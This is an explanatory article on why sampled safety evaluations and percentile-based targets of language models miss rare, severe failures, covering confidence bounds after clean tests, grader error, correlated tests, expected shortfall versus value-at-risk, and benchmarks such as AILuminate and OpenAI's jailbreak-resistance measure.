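# Tail risks that sampled safety evaluations and percentile-based safety targets leave unmeasured

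## What sampled tests and percentile targets measure

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests how often, or how badly, the model does something its developer does not want, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting a user's files without asking. Most safety evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are sampled evaluations, in which the developer runs the model on a limited set of inputs and scores the responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen every day after release.

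Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times, sees no failures and releases it, and the model then handles 10 million conversations a day. Suppose also that one conversation in a million ends in a serious failure, which the developer has no way of knowing. Working through this case introduces most of the ideas needed to think about rare failures.

### From a set of inputs to a reported rate

The developer first chooses inputs, usually called prompts. For one test described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, OpenAI took conversations from real use and deliberately focused on cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI warns in the card that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic.

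A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token at random from a weighted list of options, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that safety benchmarks mostly take only one to three responses per prompt and often set the temperature to zero. At zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, and the variation largely disappears.

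A grader, which may be a person but is often another model, then decides whether each response counts as a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that scores harm in five steps from 0 to 1, and counts a response as harmful if it scores 0.75 or higher. Broadwater counts every response that the grader does not label safe and coherent, so gibberish is also a failure. The same responses could have different failure rates under these two rules.

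Graders also make mistakes, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real failures. In 10,000 tests, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms, while a one-in-a-million failure will occur 0.01 times on average. Someone can reread the flagged responses and discard the false alarms, but that won't catch a harmful response that the grader passed.

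Finally, the developer reports a rate and compares it with a target. OpenAI's main figure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. The remaining share is the failure rate. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters and other safeguards its products use, so the rate measures the safety of the model alone.

### Which population the rate refers to

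A failure rate is the share of inputs that produce a failure, so reporting one requires stating the population of inputs, called the reference distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so the test matters for what it implies about the questions it left out. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

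Researchers draw test prompts from very different populations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, take school maths problems, vary the names and numbers, and give every variant equal weight. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) starts from stored conversations with earlier models, which are much closer to what a new model will receive in use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by a fixed mathematical procedure. They state that a failure probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, and that the probabilities they report are for controlled comparison and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

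For the model with 10,000 clean tests, the simplest assumption is that the tests and the later conversations come from the same population. This assumption favors the developer. Jones and colleagues also make it in their forecasts, with good reason, because it isolates the effect of scale by ruling out a mismatch between tests and real use.

### Two sources of chance

Whether a conversation ends in failure depends on which input is drawn (the user, the request and its wording) and which response the model samples for it. An input's query risk is the probability that the model produces a harmful response to it. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. The failure rate p is the average of the query risk q(x) over inputs x in the reference distribution.

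Quite different models can have that same average. Suppose p is one in a million. In a "diffuse" model, every input carries a query risk of one in a million, while a "concentrated" model fails every time on one input in a million and never on the rest. The two are hard to tell apart in daily traffic because they produce the same number of failures on average, but the diffuse model is much more likely to fail in a test that repeats each input. If the developer takes 10,000 inputs and asks each one 100 times, the diffuse model has a million chances to fail and will show at least one failure with a probability of about 63%. The concentrated model will show one only if a triggering input is among the 10,000, which has a probability of about 1%, and repeating the inputs doesn't raise that probability.

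Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two kinds of variation data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the model's varying answers to one question. They add up exactly. For a yes-or-no failure, the rule is

p(1 − p) = Var[q(x)] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))]

where Var is the variance across inputs and E the average across inputs. The left side is the total variance of a single test result. Data noise is the term with Var, and it accounts for all the variance in the concentrated model. Prediction noise is the term with E, and it accounts for all of it in the diffuse one. Drawing K responses per input divides the prediction noise by K and leaves the data noise where it was, a point that Miller had already worked out. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the numbers steadier. Doing so changes the behaviour under study, and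 it may simply move the variation into differences between questions, where extra responses cannot reduce it.

Published probabilities do not always cover the random draws of both prompts and responses. Eshra and colleagues remove the randomness from the model's responses, so their probability concerns only prompts. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so the query risk they estimate concerns only responses. Both are sensible to measure, but neither can replace the other.

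### Severity, percentiles and targets

A failure rate counts all failures equally, regardless of their severity, which is how much harm each one does. To measure severity, the grader has to give a number instead of a yes or no. Eshra and colleagues score each response so that larger values are more extreme, then estimate the probability that a response reaches a set threshold. The score can be as simple as the number of tokens in the response, which they use when the concern is runaway computing cost. Raising the threshold focuses the measurement on the tail, the rare and most severe end of the distribution of outcomes.

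The 99th percentile of severity is the level that 99% of responses do not exceed. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a percentile target. An organisation planning a chatbot decides that at least 92.5% of responses must score below 0.05 for toxicity, and it wants 95% confidence in this to guard against an unrepresentative test sample. If the chatbot gives one response in each of 10 million conversations a day, the remaining 7.5% is 750,000 responses, and the target does not limit how toxic any of them can be. A measure called expected shortfall can be added to show how severe the responses beyond a percentile are on average. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms in language models, calculates it by averaging the risk scores from the 95th percentile upwards.

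Safety targets take three main forms. A rate target limits how often failures happen, and engineers often state it in "nines". As Kim and colleagues point out, 99.9% reliability allows 1,000 failures per million queries and 99.999% allows ten. A percentile target limits how severe outcomes may be in a stated share of cases. It can be restated as a rate target, because requiring 99% of responses to stay at or below a severity limit is the same as allowing at most 1% to exceed it. In either form, a response just over the limit counts the same as a catastrophe. A worst-case target applies to the single worst result. OpenAI uses one when it tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n of an attacker's attempts. The standard gets stricter as n grows, but no finite n covers every possible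 attack. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment work should meet a similar standard, with limits on both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes, whereas mainstream evaluation reports averages. Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, suits worst-case targets well, but the failures it finds do not by themselves give a failure rate.

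### Ten failures a day

The arithmetic for the released model is short. Count each conversation as one trial. The expected number of failures is the number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 per day

The same multiplication for the 10,000 tests gives 0.01 expected failures, so the developer has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure before release. Failures appear after release, even though the test was sound and the model has not changed, because the model then has a thousand times as many opportunities to fail each day as it had in testing.

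Ten failures a day is an average. If conversations fail independently, the daily count will be between 4 and 17 on about 39 days out of 40, and a day with no failures will occur roughly once in 60 years. Independence is a simplifying assumption. Broadwater models each response as an independent trial, but cautions that shared server conditions may make responses depend on one another. Users can also make failures cluster by sharing a prompt that causes them. This dependence leaves the long-run average at ten, but quiet weeks may alternate with a day of several hundred failures.

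The expected number of failures differs from the probability of at least one. With n conversations at the same risk p, the expected number is n × p and the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Where query risks differ, Jones and colleagues multiply together each query's chance of passing safely and subtract the product from one. The expected number and the probability nearly agree while n × p is far below one, but diverge as it grows. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat them as equal for a million queries at one-in-a-million risk, where the expected number is 1 but the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. At 10 million conversations with the same risk, the expected number is 10 and the probability is 99.995%.

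### No failures seen, few failures, no failures possible

"The model passed its safety tests" can mean several things, and the differences matter a good deal at this scale.

The most modest interpretation of a test with no recorded failures is that none were seen in the 10,000 responses tested. Anyone with the records and a reliable grader can check this claim, which does not cover other conversations.

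A clean test result can also be read as a stronger claim, that failures are rarer than some rate. This is an inference, so it needs a reference distribution, a sample that fairly represents it, and a stated level of confidence. If 10,000 independent tests from such a sample produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. These tests are not enough to show a rate below one in a million, so a developer making that claim needs another kind of evidence.

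The strongest meaning is that failures cannot happen, and no quantity of sampling gets there. What can is an argument from the way the system works: a model with no connection to an email account cannot send email from it. Arguments of this sort are hard to make about what a model might write. Before any cut-off, the list from which it picks each token gives every token some weight, however small, so very few responses have a probability of exactly zero. Developers can trim the unlikely tokens or block certain outputs with a filter, but then the claim is only as good as the trimming or the filter. (A probability can of course be so small that nobody need care about it, but then the developer is claiming a very low rate and owes evidence for it.)

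OpenAI's card states that seeing no failures in its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings. The same is true for the developer with 10,000 clean tests. The developer can correctly report seeing no failures and can defend an estimate of fewer than 3 in 10,000, but can't correctly claim that a failure is impossible, because ten users will encounter one on an average day.

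## How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on the product np. Running ten times as many tests therefore gives about the same chance of seeing a failure that is ten times as rare.

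The detection floor of a set of tests is the failure rate below which the tests are unlikely to show even one failure. If "unlikely" means less than a 50% chance, the floor for n tests is about 0.7/n, or 7 in 100,000 for the developer's 10,000 tests. The one-in-a-million failure is 70 times rarer than that, so the tests had only a 1% chance of showing it.

### What a clean result rules out

The same formula, run backwards, gives the failure rates that would make a clean result surprising. Setting the chance of a clean run at 5% gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound after n clean tests. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, solve for the number of tests instead:

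n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

where C is the confidence wanted. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

The developer's bound of 3 in 10,000 allows up to 3,000 failures a day across 10 million conversations. The true number in the example is ten a day, but the test cannot distinguish ten from several hundred, and can only barely distinguish it from 3,000.

| Clean tests | Chance that a one-in-a-million failure would have appeared | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
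|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | almost 100% | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once a day on average, a developer needs to test it on about three days' worth of traffic without seeing a failure, however large the daily traffic is.

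The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If the true rate were above 3/n, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. To turn that into a probability that this particular model is safe, we also need an estimate of how safe it was likely to be before the tests.

If the n tests produce one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Measuring the rate takes more tests than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 observed failures, which would take about 96 million tests at a failure rate of one in a million.

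### Tests that overlap, and conversations they miss

This assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each. If the rewordings of a scenario always pass or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is about 3 in 100. Real rewordings fall between this extreme and full independence, since Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording can change a harmful request's query risk by several orders of magnitude.

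Doubt about whether tests are independent can even make confidence fall as a system passes more of them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who starts 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. They calculate the lowest confidence in the 1-in-10,000 target that is compatible with the assessor's starting beliefs. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, every clean test raises this figure. If the assessor allows some chance that one failure makes the next more likely, the figure rises at first and then falls as clean tests accumulate.

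A very long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the test cases are unusually easy or that the grader is missing failures. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, after enough tests, a few failures among many successes support more confidence than no failures. Salako and Zhao assume the worst case that the starting beliefs allow, so an assessor with good reason to trust the tests need not reach the same conclusion. A developer can reduce the doubt about the grader by planting known failures among the responses and checking that the grader flags them.

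Running more tests also doesn't fix a mismatch between the tests and real use. Suppose the test set leaves out a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of traffic, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 such conversations. With 10 million conversations a day, 100,000 are of this kind, and the model fails in 100 of them. Three million tests without any such conversations could all pass, and the 100 daily failures would continue. Replaying real traffic reduces this problem, at least for the kinds of conversation that users have already had.

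### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Sampling one response to each of 10,000 different prompts is a good way to bound the average failure rate, but it supports almost no conclusion about any particular prompt. After one response with no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on that prompt's query risk is 95%.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a single response gives a misleading result. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using four temperatures and five random seeds for each prompt. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced responses with different labels (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

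Some of this instability comes from the grader. Requests for copyrighted text account for most of the least stable prompts on Llama. Larsen recommends up to ten responses per prompt, which is reasonable for learning how a model usually responds but far too few to find a rare response. A prompt with a query risk of one in 1,000 would produce no failures in ten responses about 99% of the time.

Angell and colleagues went much further, collecting more than 15 million responses from five models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 such requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without adding any jailbreaks. One request is for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The researchers sampled each model 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, and also collected a single response per request at temperature zero.

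| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most-likely response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Five requests produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B when the test sampled one response per request, and about 230 did with repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more after 1,000 responses per request. A developer choosing the safer of the two could therefore pick either one, depending on how many times the test repeats each request.

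The 74% is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. A request with a query risk of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, so the share of Llama's answers that were harmful could be much lower than 74%. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of responses, although the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the researchers drew more responses at the same temperature.

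A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would put a completely safe request on the list 63% of the time. False alarms probably don't explain most of the result, because the same grader found a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of requests. To do so, they would have to be much more common for some models than for others.

For 26% of requests, Llama gave no harmful answer in 10,000 responses, but the upper bound on query risk for each of these requests is still 3 in 10,000. Brute-force sampling quickly takes too much compute for rarer failures, so Angell and colleagues developed an estimator that needs less.

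### When the grader fails more often than the model

For rare failures, the grader can be a tighter limit than the number of tests. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the failure rate that a grader reports to the true one:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

A grader's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it catches. If a grader has an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, the reported failure rate is 0.1% for a model that never fails and 0.10009% for a model that fails once in a million responses.

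*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect grader makes very inaccurate models look better than they are and very accurate ones look worse. Evaluators can correct this bias if they know the grader's error rates. Feng and colleagues have people label a small sample, use it to estimate both error rates, and tighten the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many automatic ones.

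These methods suit failures that are fairly common. One of Feng and colleagues' main illustrations uses 100 human labels, 10,000 automatic ones and a maximum acceptable failure rate of 25%. If the maximum were one in a million, their formula implies that people would have to label more than three billion harmless responses to estimate the false positive rate of the grader described above precisely enough. Reading every response in a 3-million-response test would take them about a thousandth as much work.

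Rereading only the flagged responses takes less work, with about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, but it doesn't find the failures the grader missed. If the grader catches only a fraction of failures, its true positive rate (TPR), the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3/(n × TPR). For a grader that catches one failure in five, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is equivalent to 15,000 failures a day.

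There is some evidence that graders tend to err toward missing violations. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared the verdicts of four AI graders with human labels. Three of the four missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. One of these, Fanar, made between about five and twenty times as many misses as false flags, depending on the instructions. ChatGPT erred the other way. These ratios depend partly on how many violations the benchmark contains, so they don't carry over directly to a test where almost every response is harmless.

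*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines graders for AI agents that carry out transactions, notes that research on graders usually measures how well they agree with people and seldom what they miss. If one response in a million is harmful, a grader that passes everything misses every harmful response but still agrees with a careful human reader 99.9999% of the time. The paper argues that developers should use a grader's measured miss rate to correct the quality they report. But they need real failures to measure that rate, and a developer with a very safe model has hardly any. The developer can use failures from weaker models instead, though these may be easier to spot.

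### The argument from reliability engineering

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered control software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

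Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not remove the need for very long tests. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement at ten inputs per second. Finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

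Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, made a similar case in the same year. Part of their argument was Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees a run of tests without a failure should give only about even odds that the next run of the same length will also have none. The developer's 10,000 clean tests would therefore support only about even odds of getting through the next 10,000 conversations without a failure, and at 10 million conversations a day, those take less than a minute and a half.

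Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates.

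Measuring the failure rates of several safeguards separately and multiplying them takes fewer tests, but it can understate how often the safeguards fail together. Suppose a model produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. The combined rate is as low as one in a million only if the filter catches this model's harmful answers at least as reliably as it caught those in its own tests. Butler and Finelli describe the same assumption in systems that run several separately written programs and let them vote. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

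Testing the combination as a whole runs into the original problem again. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would underestimate the probability of joint failure by a factor of several hundred.

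Developers can test language models faster than engineers can test aircraft, because they can run many copies at once and conversations don't have to take place at human speed. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that their argument might not apply to a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The more than 15 million responses in the repeated-sampling experiment suggest that 3 million tests of short exchanges are affordable. Finding 3 million realistic, varied conversations and grading them reliably is harder. Long tasks in which an agent works for hours are also much more expensive to repeat. And if a harm is so severe that even one case in a billion is too many, showing that it is rarer than that would take 3 billion tests without a failure, which leaves the developer in roughly the same position as the aircraft engineers.

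### What evidence about the design can add

The usual reply is that nobody tests a system in complete ignorance of how its makers built it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how much this knowledge can be worth. Their assessor has some confidence θ, before any road testing, that a self-driving car meets a demanding goal ε, and wants to show that the failure rate is below a looser bound b. The method takes the worst case compatible with that belief, in which all the remaining doubt sits on rates right at the bound. For a clean test and a final confidence C, their result reduces approximately to

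n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (b − ε)

With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. Kalra and Paddock's method needs 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. (The two methods use "confidence" in different senses, so the comparison is a rough one.)

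The same formula works for the chatbot. If the developer is 90% confident beforehand that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million, about 750,000 clean tests are enough to show a rate below one in a million. At 10% confidence, it takes 5.2 million. The first case needs fewer tests because they only have to raise confidence from 90% to 95%, but most of the developer's effort has already gone into justifying the 90%. No number of clean tests can support a bound stricter than the one in 100 million assumed in the prior belief.

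Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for cars, the prior confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the vehicle. For a language model, it could come from limiting the model's tools or requiring a person to approve its actions, but neither would justify 90% confidence about everything the model might write.

Past testing can also supply a prior, but it loses value quickly when the system changes. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles before its makers release a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, no further testing is needed. At 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the prior about the new version is weaker. A developer who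 retrains a chatbot every few weeks faces the same difficulty each time.

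## What a percentile target leaves out

Even if the developer could run unlimited tests and learn the exact 99th percentile of severity, a limit on that percentile would not cap the harm in the worst 1% of responses.

### Two models with the same percentiles

Let X be the severity of a randomly drawn response. Value-at-risk at level α is the percentile itself:

VaR_α = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

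Expected shortfall at level α is the average of all the percentiles above that level:

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1

At α = 0.99, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average severity of the worst 1% of responses. Two models that both do no harm in 99% of cases can differ on this measure.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with harm 0 | 99% | 99% |
| Responses with harm 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
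| Responses with harm 10,000 | none | 0.01% |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| 99.99th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | 1 | about 101 |
| Total harm in 10 million responses | 100,000 | about 10.1 million |

For Model B the calculation is (0.0099 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10,000) / 0.01 = 100.99. Both models also fail 1% of the time, so neither a failure-rate target nor any percentile target up to the 99.99th can distinguish them.

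A stricter percentile can still miss rarer failures. A limit at the 99.999th percentile would catch Model B, but not a third model that does harm of 10,000 once in a million responses. That model would cause ten such failures a day, and together they would do as much harm as all its minor failures. Its expected shortfall at 99% is about 2, compared with 1 for Model A. The difference is visible but much diluted, because the average covers the worst 1% of responses and only one in 10,000 of those is catastrophic.

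Many papers, including *SHARP*, write expected shortfall more simply, as the average of X over all cases where X is at least VaR_α. The two formulas agree when scores vary continuously, but they can differ greatly when many responses share the same score, as harmless responses usually do. Model B's 99th percentile is 0 and every response scores at least 0, so the simpler formula averages over all responses and gives 1.01 instead of 101. Sorting the responses and averaging the worst 1% avoids this error.

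### Components that pass alone and fail together

A product can also miss a percentile target that each of its parts meets. Suppose one model drafts messages and another books appointments, and each does harm in 0.8% of conversations. Each model's 99th percentile of harm is 0, so each meets a target of no harm in 99% of conversations. If their failures never occur in the same conversation, the product does harm in 1.6% of conversations and misses the target. If they fail independently, the figure is 1.59%. With ten such models failing independently, the product does harm in 7.7% of conversations.

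Expected shortfall does not have this defect. For any two sources of harm X and Y, however they depend on each other,

ES_α(X + Y) ≤ ES_α(X) + ES_α(Y)

In the example, each component has an expected shortfall of 0.8 at the 99% level, and the product as a whole has an expected shortfall of 1, which is less than the components' total of 1.6. The expected shortfall of a whole never exceeds the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls, a property called subadditivity. A company can therefore divide a harm budget among its teams and know that the whole stays within budget if each team does. In 1999, Philippe Artzner and three colleagues included subadditivity among their requirements for a "coherent" measure of risk, and value-at-risk does not meet it.

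The same defect lets a developer change a test's result by changing what counts as one system. A system that fails in 1.6% of cases misses a 99% target, but it passes if the developer tests it as two parts that each fail in 0.8% of cases.

### Why bank regulators changed measure, and what they kept

Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and for years the international rules based the amount on value-at-risk at 99%. In 2012, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes those rules, proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, mainly because value-at-risk does not capture tail risk. Two portfolios can have the same 99th percentile of loss and very different losses beyond it. The Committee adopted the change in its 2016 standard.

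The new requirement is at least as strict, even though its level is 97.5% instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and value-at-risk at 99% is 2.33, so a bank needs about the same capital as before. A bank whose extreme losses are larger than a normal distribution predicts needs more.

The Committee still uses percentiles to check whether a bank's risk model works. A supervisor counts the days on which losses exceeded the model's 99th percentile. Over 250 trading days there should be two or three, and a much larger number means the model is wrong. An AI developer could do the same by grading 10,000 randomly chosen conversations after release. If the 99th percentile from testing is right, about 100 responses will exceed it, and in 95% of such samples the count will be between about 80 and 120.

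Expected shortfall is harder to check than a percentile because the answer depends on how far each response went over the limit as well as on how many did. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule always gives the best average score to the best possible forecast of expected shortfall, although such rules exist for percentiles. Later work found a rule that does this for the two measures jointly, so the obstacle is less serious than it first seemed.

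Estimating expected shortfall also requires data from the tail, which a sampled evaluation lacks. In 10,000 tests of Model B, the expected number of responses with harm of 10,000 is one. There is a 37% chance that none appears, in which case the estimate is about 1 and Model B looks like Model A. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives an estimate of about 101, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives at least 200. By Kalra and Paddock's rule of about 96 observed failures, getting within 20% of the true value would take nearly a million tests. Estimating the 99th percentile takes far fewer. With 10,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it lies between roughly the 80th and the 120th worst response, without assuming anything about the distribution.

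Expected shortfall also demands more of graders than a percentile does, whatever the sample size. To find a percentile, a grader only has to rank responses. Expected shortfall is an average, so the grader also has to decide how much worse one response is than another, for example that it is 10,000 times as harmful. Many graders score harm from 0 to 1. If the worst outcomes of Model A and Model B all score 1, the two models have the same expected shortfall even if one model's worst outcomes are far more harmful, so switching to this better measure doesn't help distinguish them.

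These are good reasons to keep percentiles for monitoring and for explaining results to non-statisticians, but weaker reasons to make a percentile the only safety limit, especially since training a model to meet such a limit does not reward reductions in harm beyond it.

### AILuminate's top grade

MLCommons, an industry association, runs AILuminate, a family of benchmarks that grades chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes version 1.0. Contractors wrote prompts in which malicious or vulnerable users ask for something hazardous, in 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. A group of AI graders labels each response as violating or not, without rating how severe a violation is. For an Excellent grade, at most 0.1% of responses may be violating, which is equivalent to a percentile target of 99.9%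 acceptable responses.

The other four grades are relative to a reference, the worse-scoring of the two best small open models. A system earns Very Good if its violation rate is at most half the reference's, and Poor if it is at least three times the reference's. An unchanged system can therefore drop a grade as open models improve. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, which no system could meet in 2025. Ghosh and colleagues made it that strict to encourage progress.

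The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. By the arithmetic for clean tests, this is enough to learn something about the overall rate but not enough to confirm the 0.1% limit for any single hazard.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| No violations in 1,000 prompts (one hazard) | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1 violation in 1,000 prompts (one hazard) | 0.1% | 0.47% |
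| 12 violations in 12,000 prompts (all hazards) | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 6 violations in 12,000 prompts (all hazards) | 0.05% | just under 0.1% |

A system with a perfect score on weapons could still have a true violation rate three times the limit. Showing that the rate for one hazard is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no violations. Across all hazards, a system can have 12 violations and still earn the grade, but it would need six or fewer to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is within the limit. These bounds generously assume that the prompts are independent, although the contractors could generate some of them as variants of others.

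Small categories are common elsewhere too. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) gives o3 a perfect score for refusing to produce extremist propaganda. The category has 30 prompts, so the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

A system can also earn an overall AILuminate grade of Excellent when its failures are concentrated in one hazard. If all 12 permitted violations fell in the same hazard, the violation rate there would be 1.2%. The separate hazard grades would show this if the reader checked them.

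Neither grade accounts for severity. The benchmark counts financial advice without a disclaimer as one violation, the same as help with building a chemical weapon. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of probability and severity, but they state that they did not design the hazard categories to assess actual harm, and they list graded scoring as a possible improvement.

Grader error may matter more than all of this. It was the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed. They designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, even though this causes many false alarms. Much of the resulting bias cancels in the relative grades, because the same graders score the reference system, but none of it cancels for the fixed limit. If the graders wrongly flag two harmless responses in 1,000, a model that never violates the rules will usually miss the Excellent grade.

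Finally, the 0.1% refers to prompts from people seeking hazardous answers. If one in 100 of the developer's 10 million daily conversations included such a prompt, a model exactly at the limit would give 100 violating responses a day. Nobody can work out the real number without knowing how common such conversations are.

### OpenAI's score for the strongest tenth of attacks

For a time, OpenAI published a measure of safety in the tail. In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported results on StrongREJECT, the benchmark of harmful requests that Angell and colleagues also used, this time with jailbreaks added. The measure, goodness@0.1, is the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt.

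For each harmful request, OpenAI probably averages the model's safety scores over the tenth of attacks that work best, then averages the results over requests. This tail average is expected shortfall at the 90% level, with attacks in place of conversations. A percentile would instead report the score at the boundary of that tenth. OpenAI does not give the number of attacks in the card or explain how it combines the scores, so this reading is not certain.

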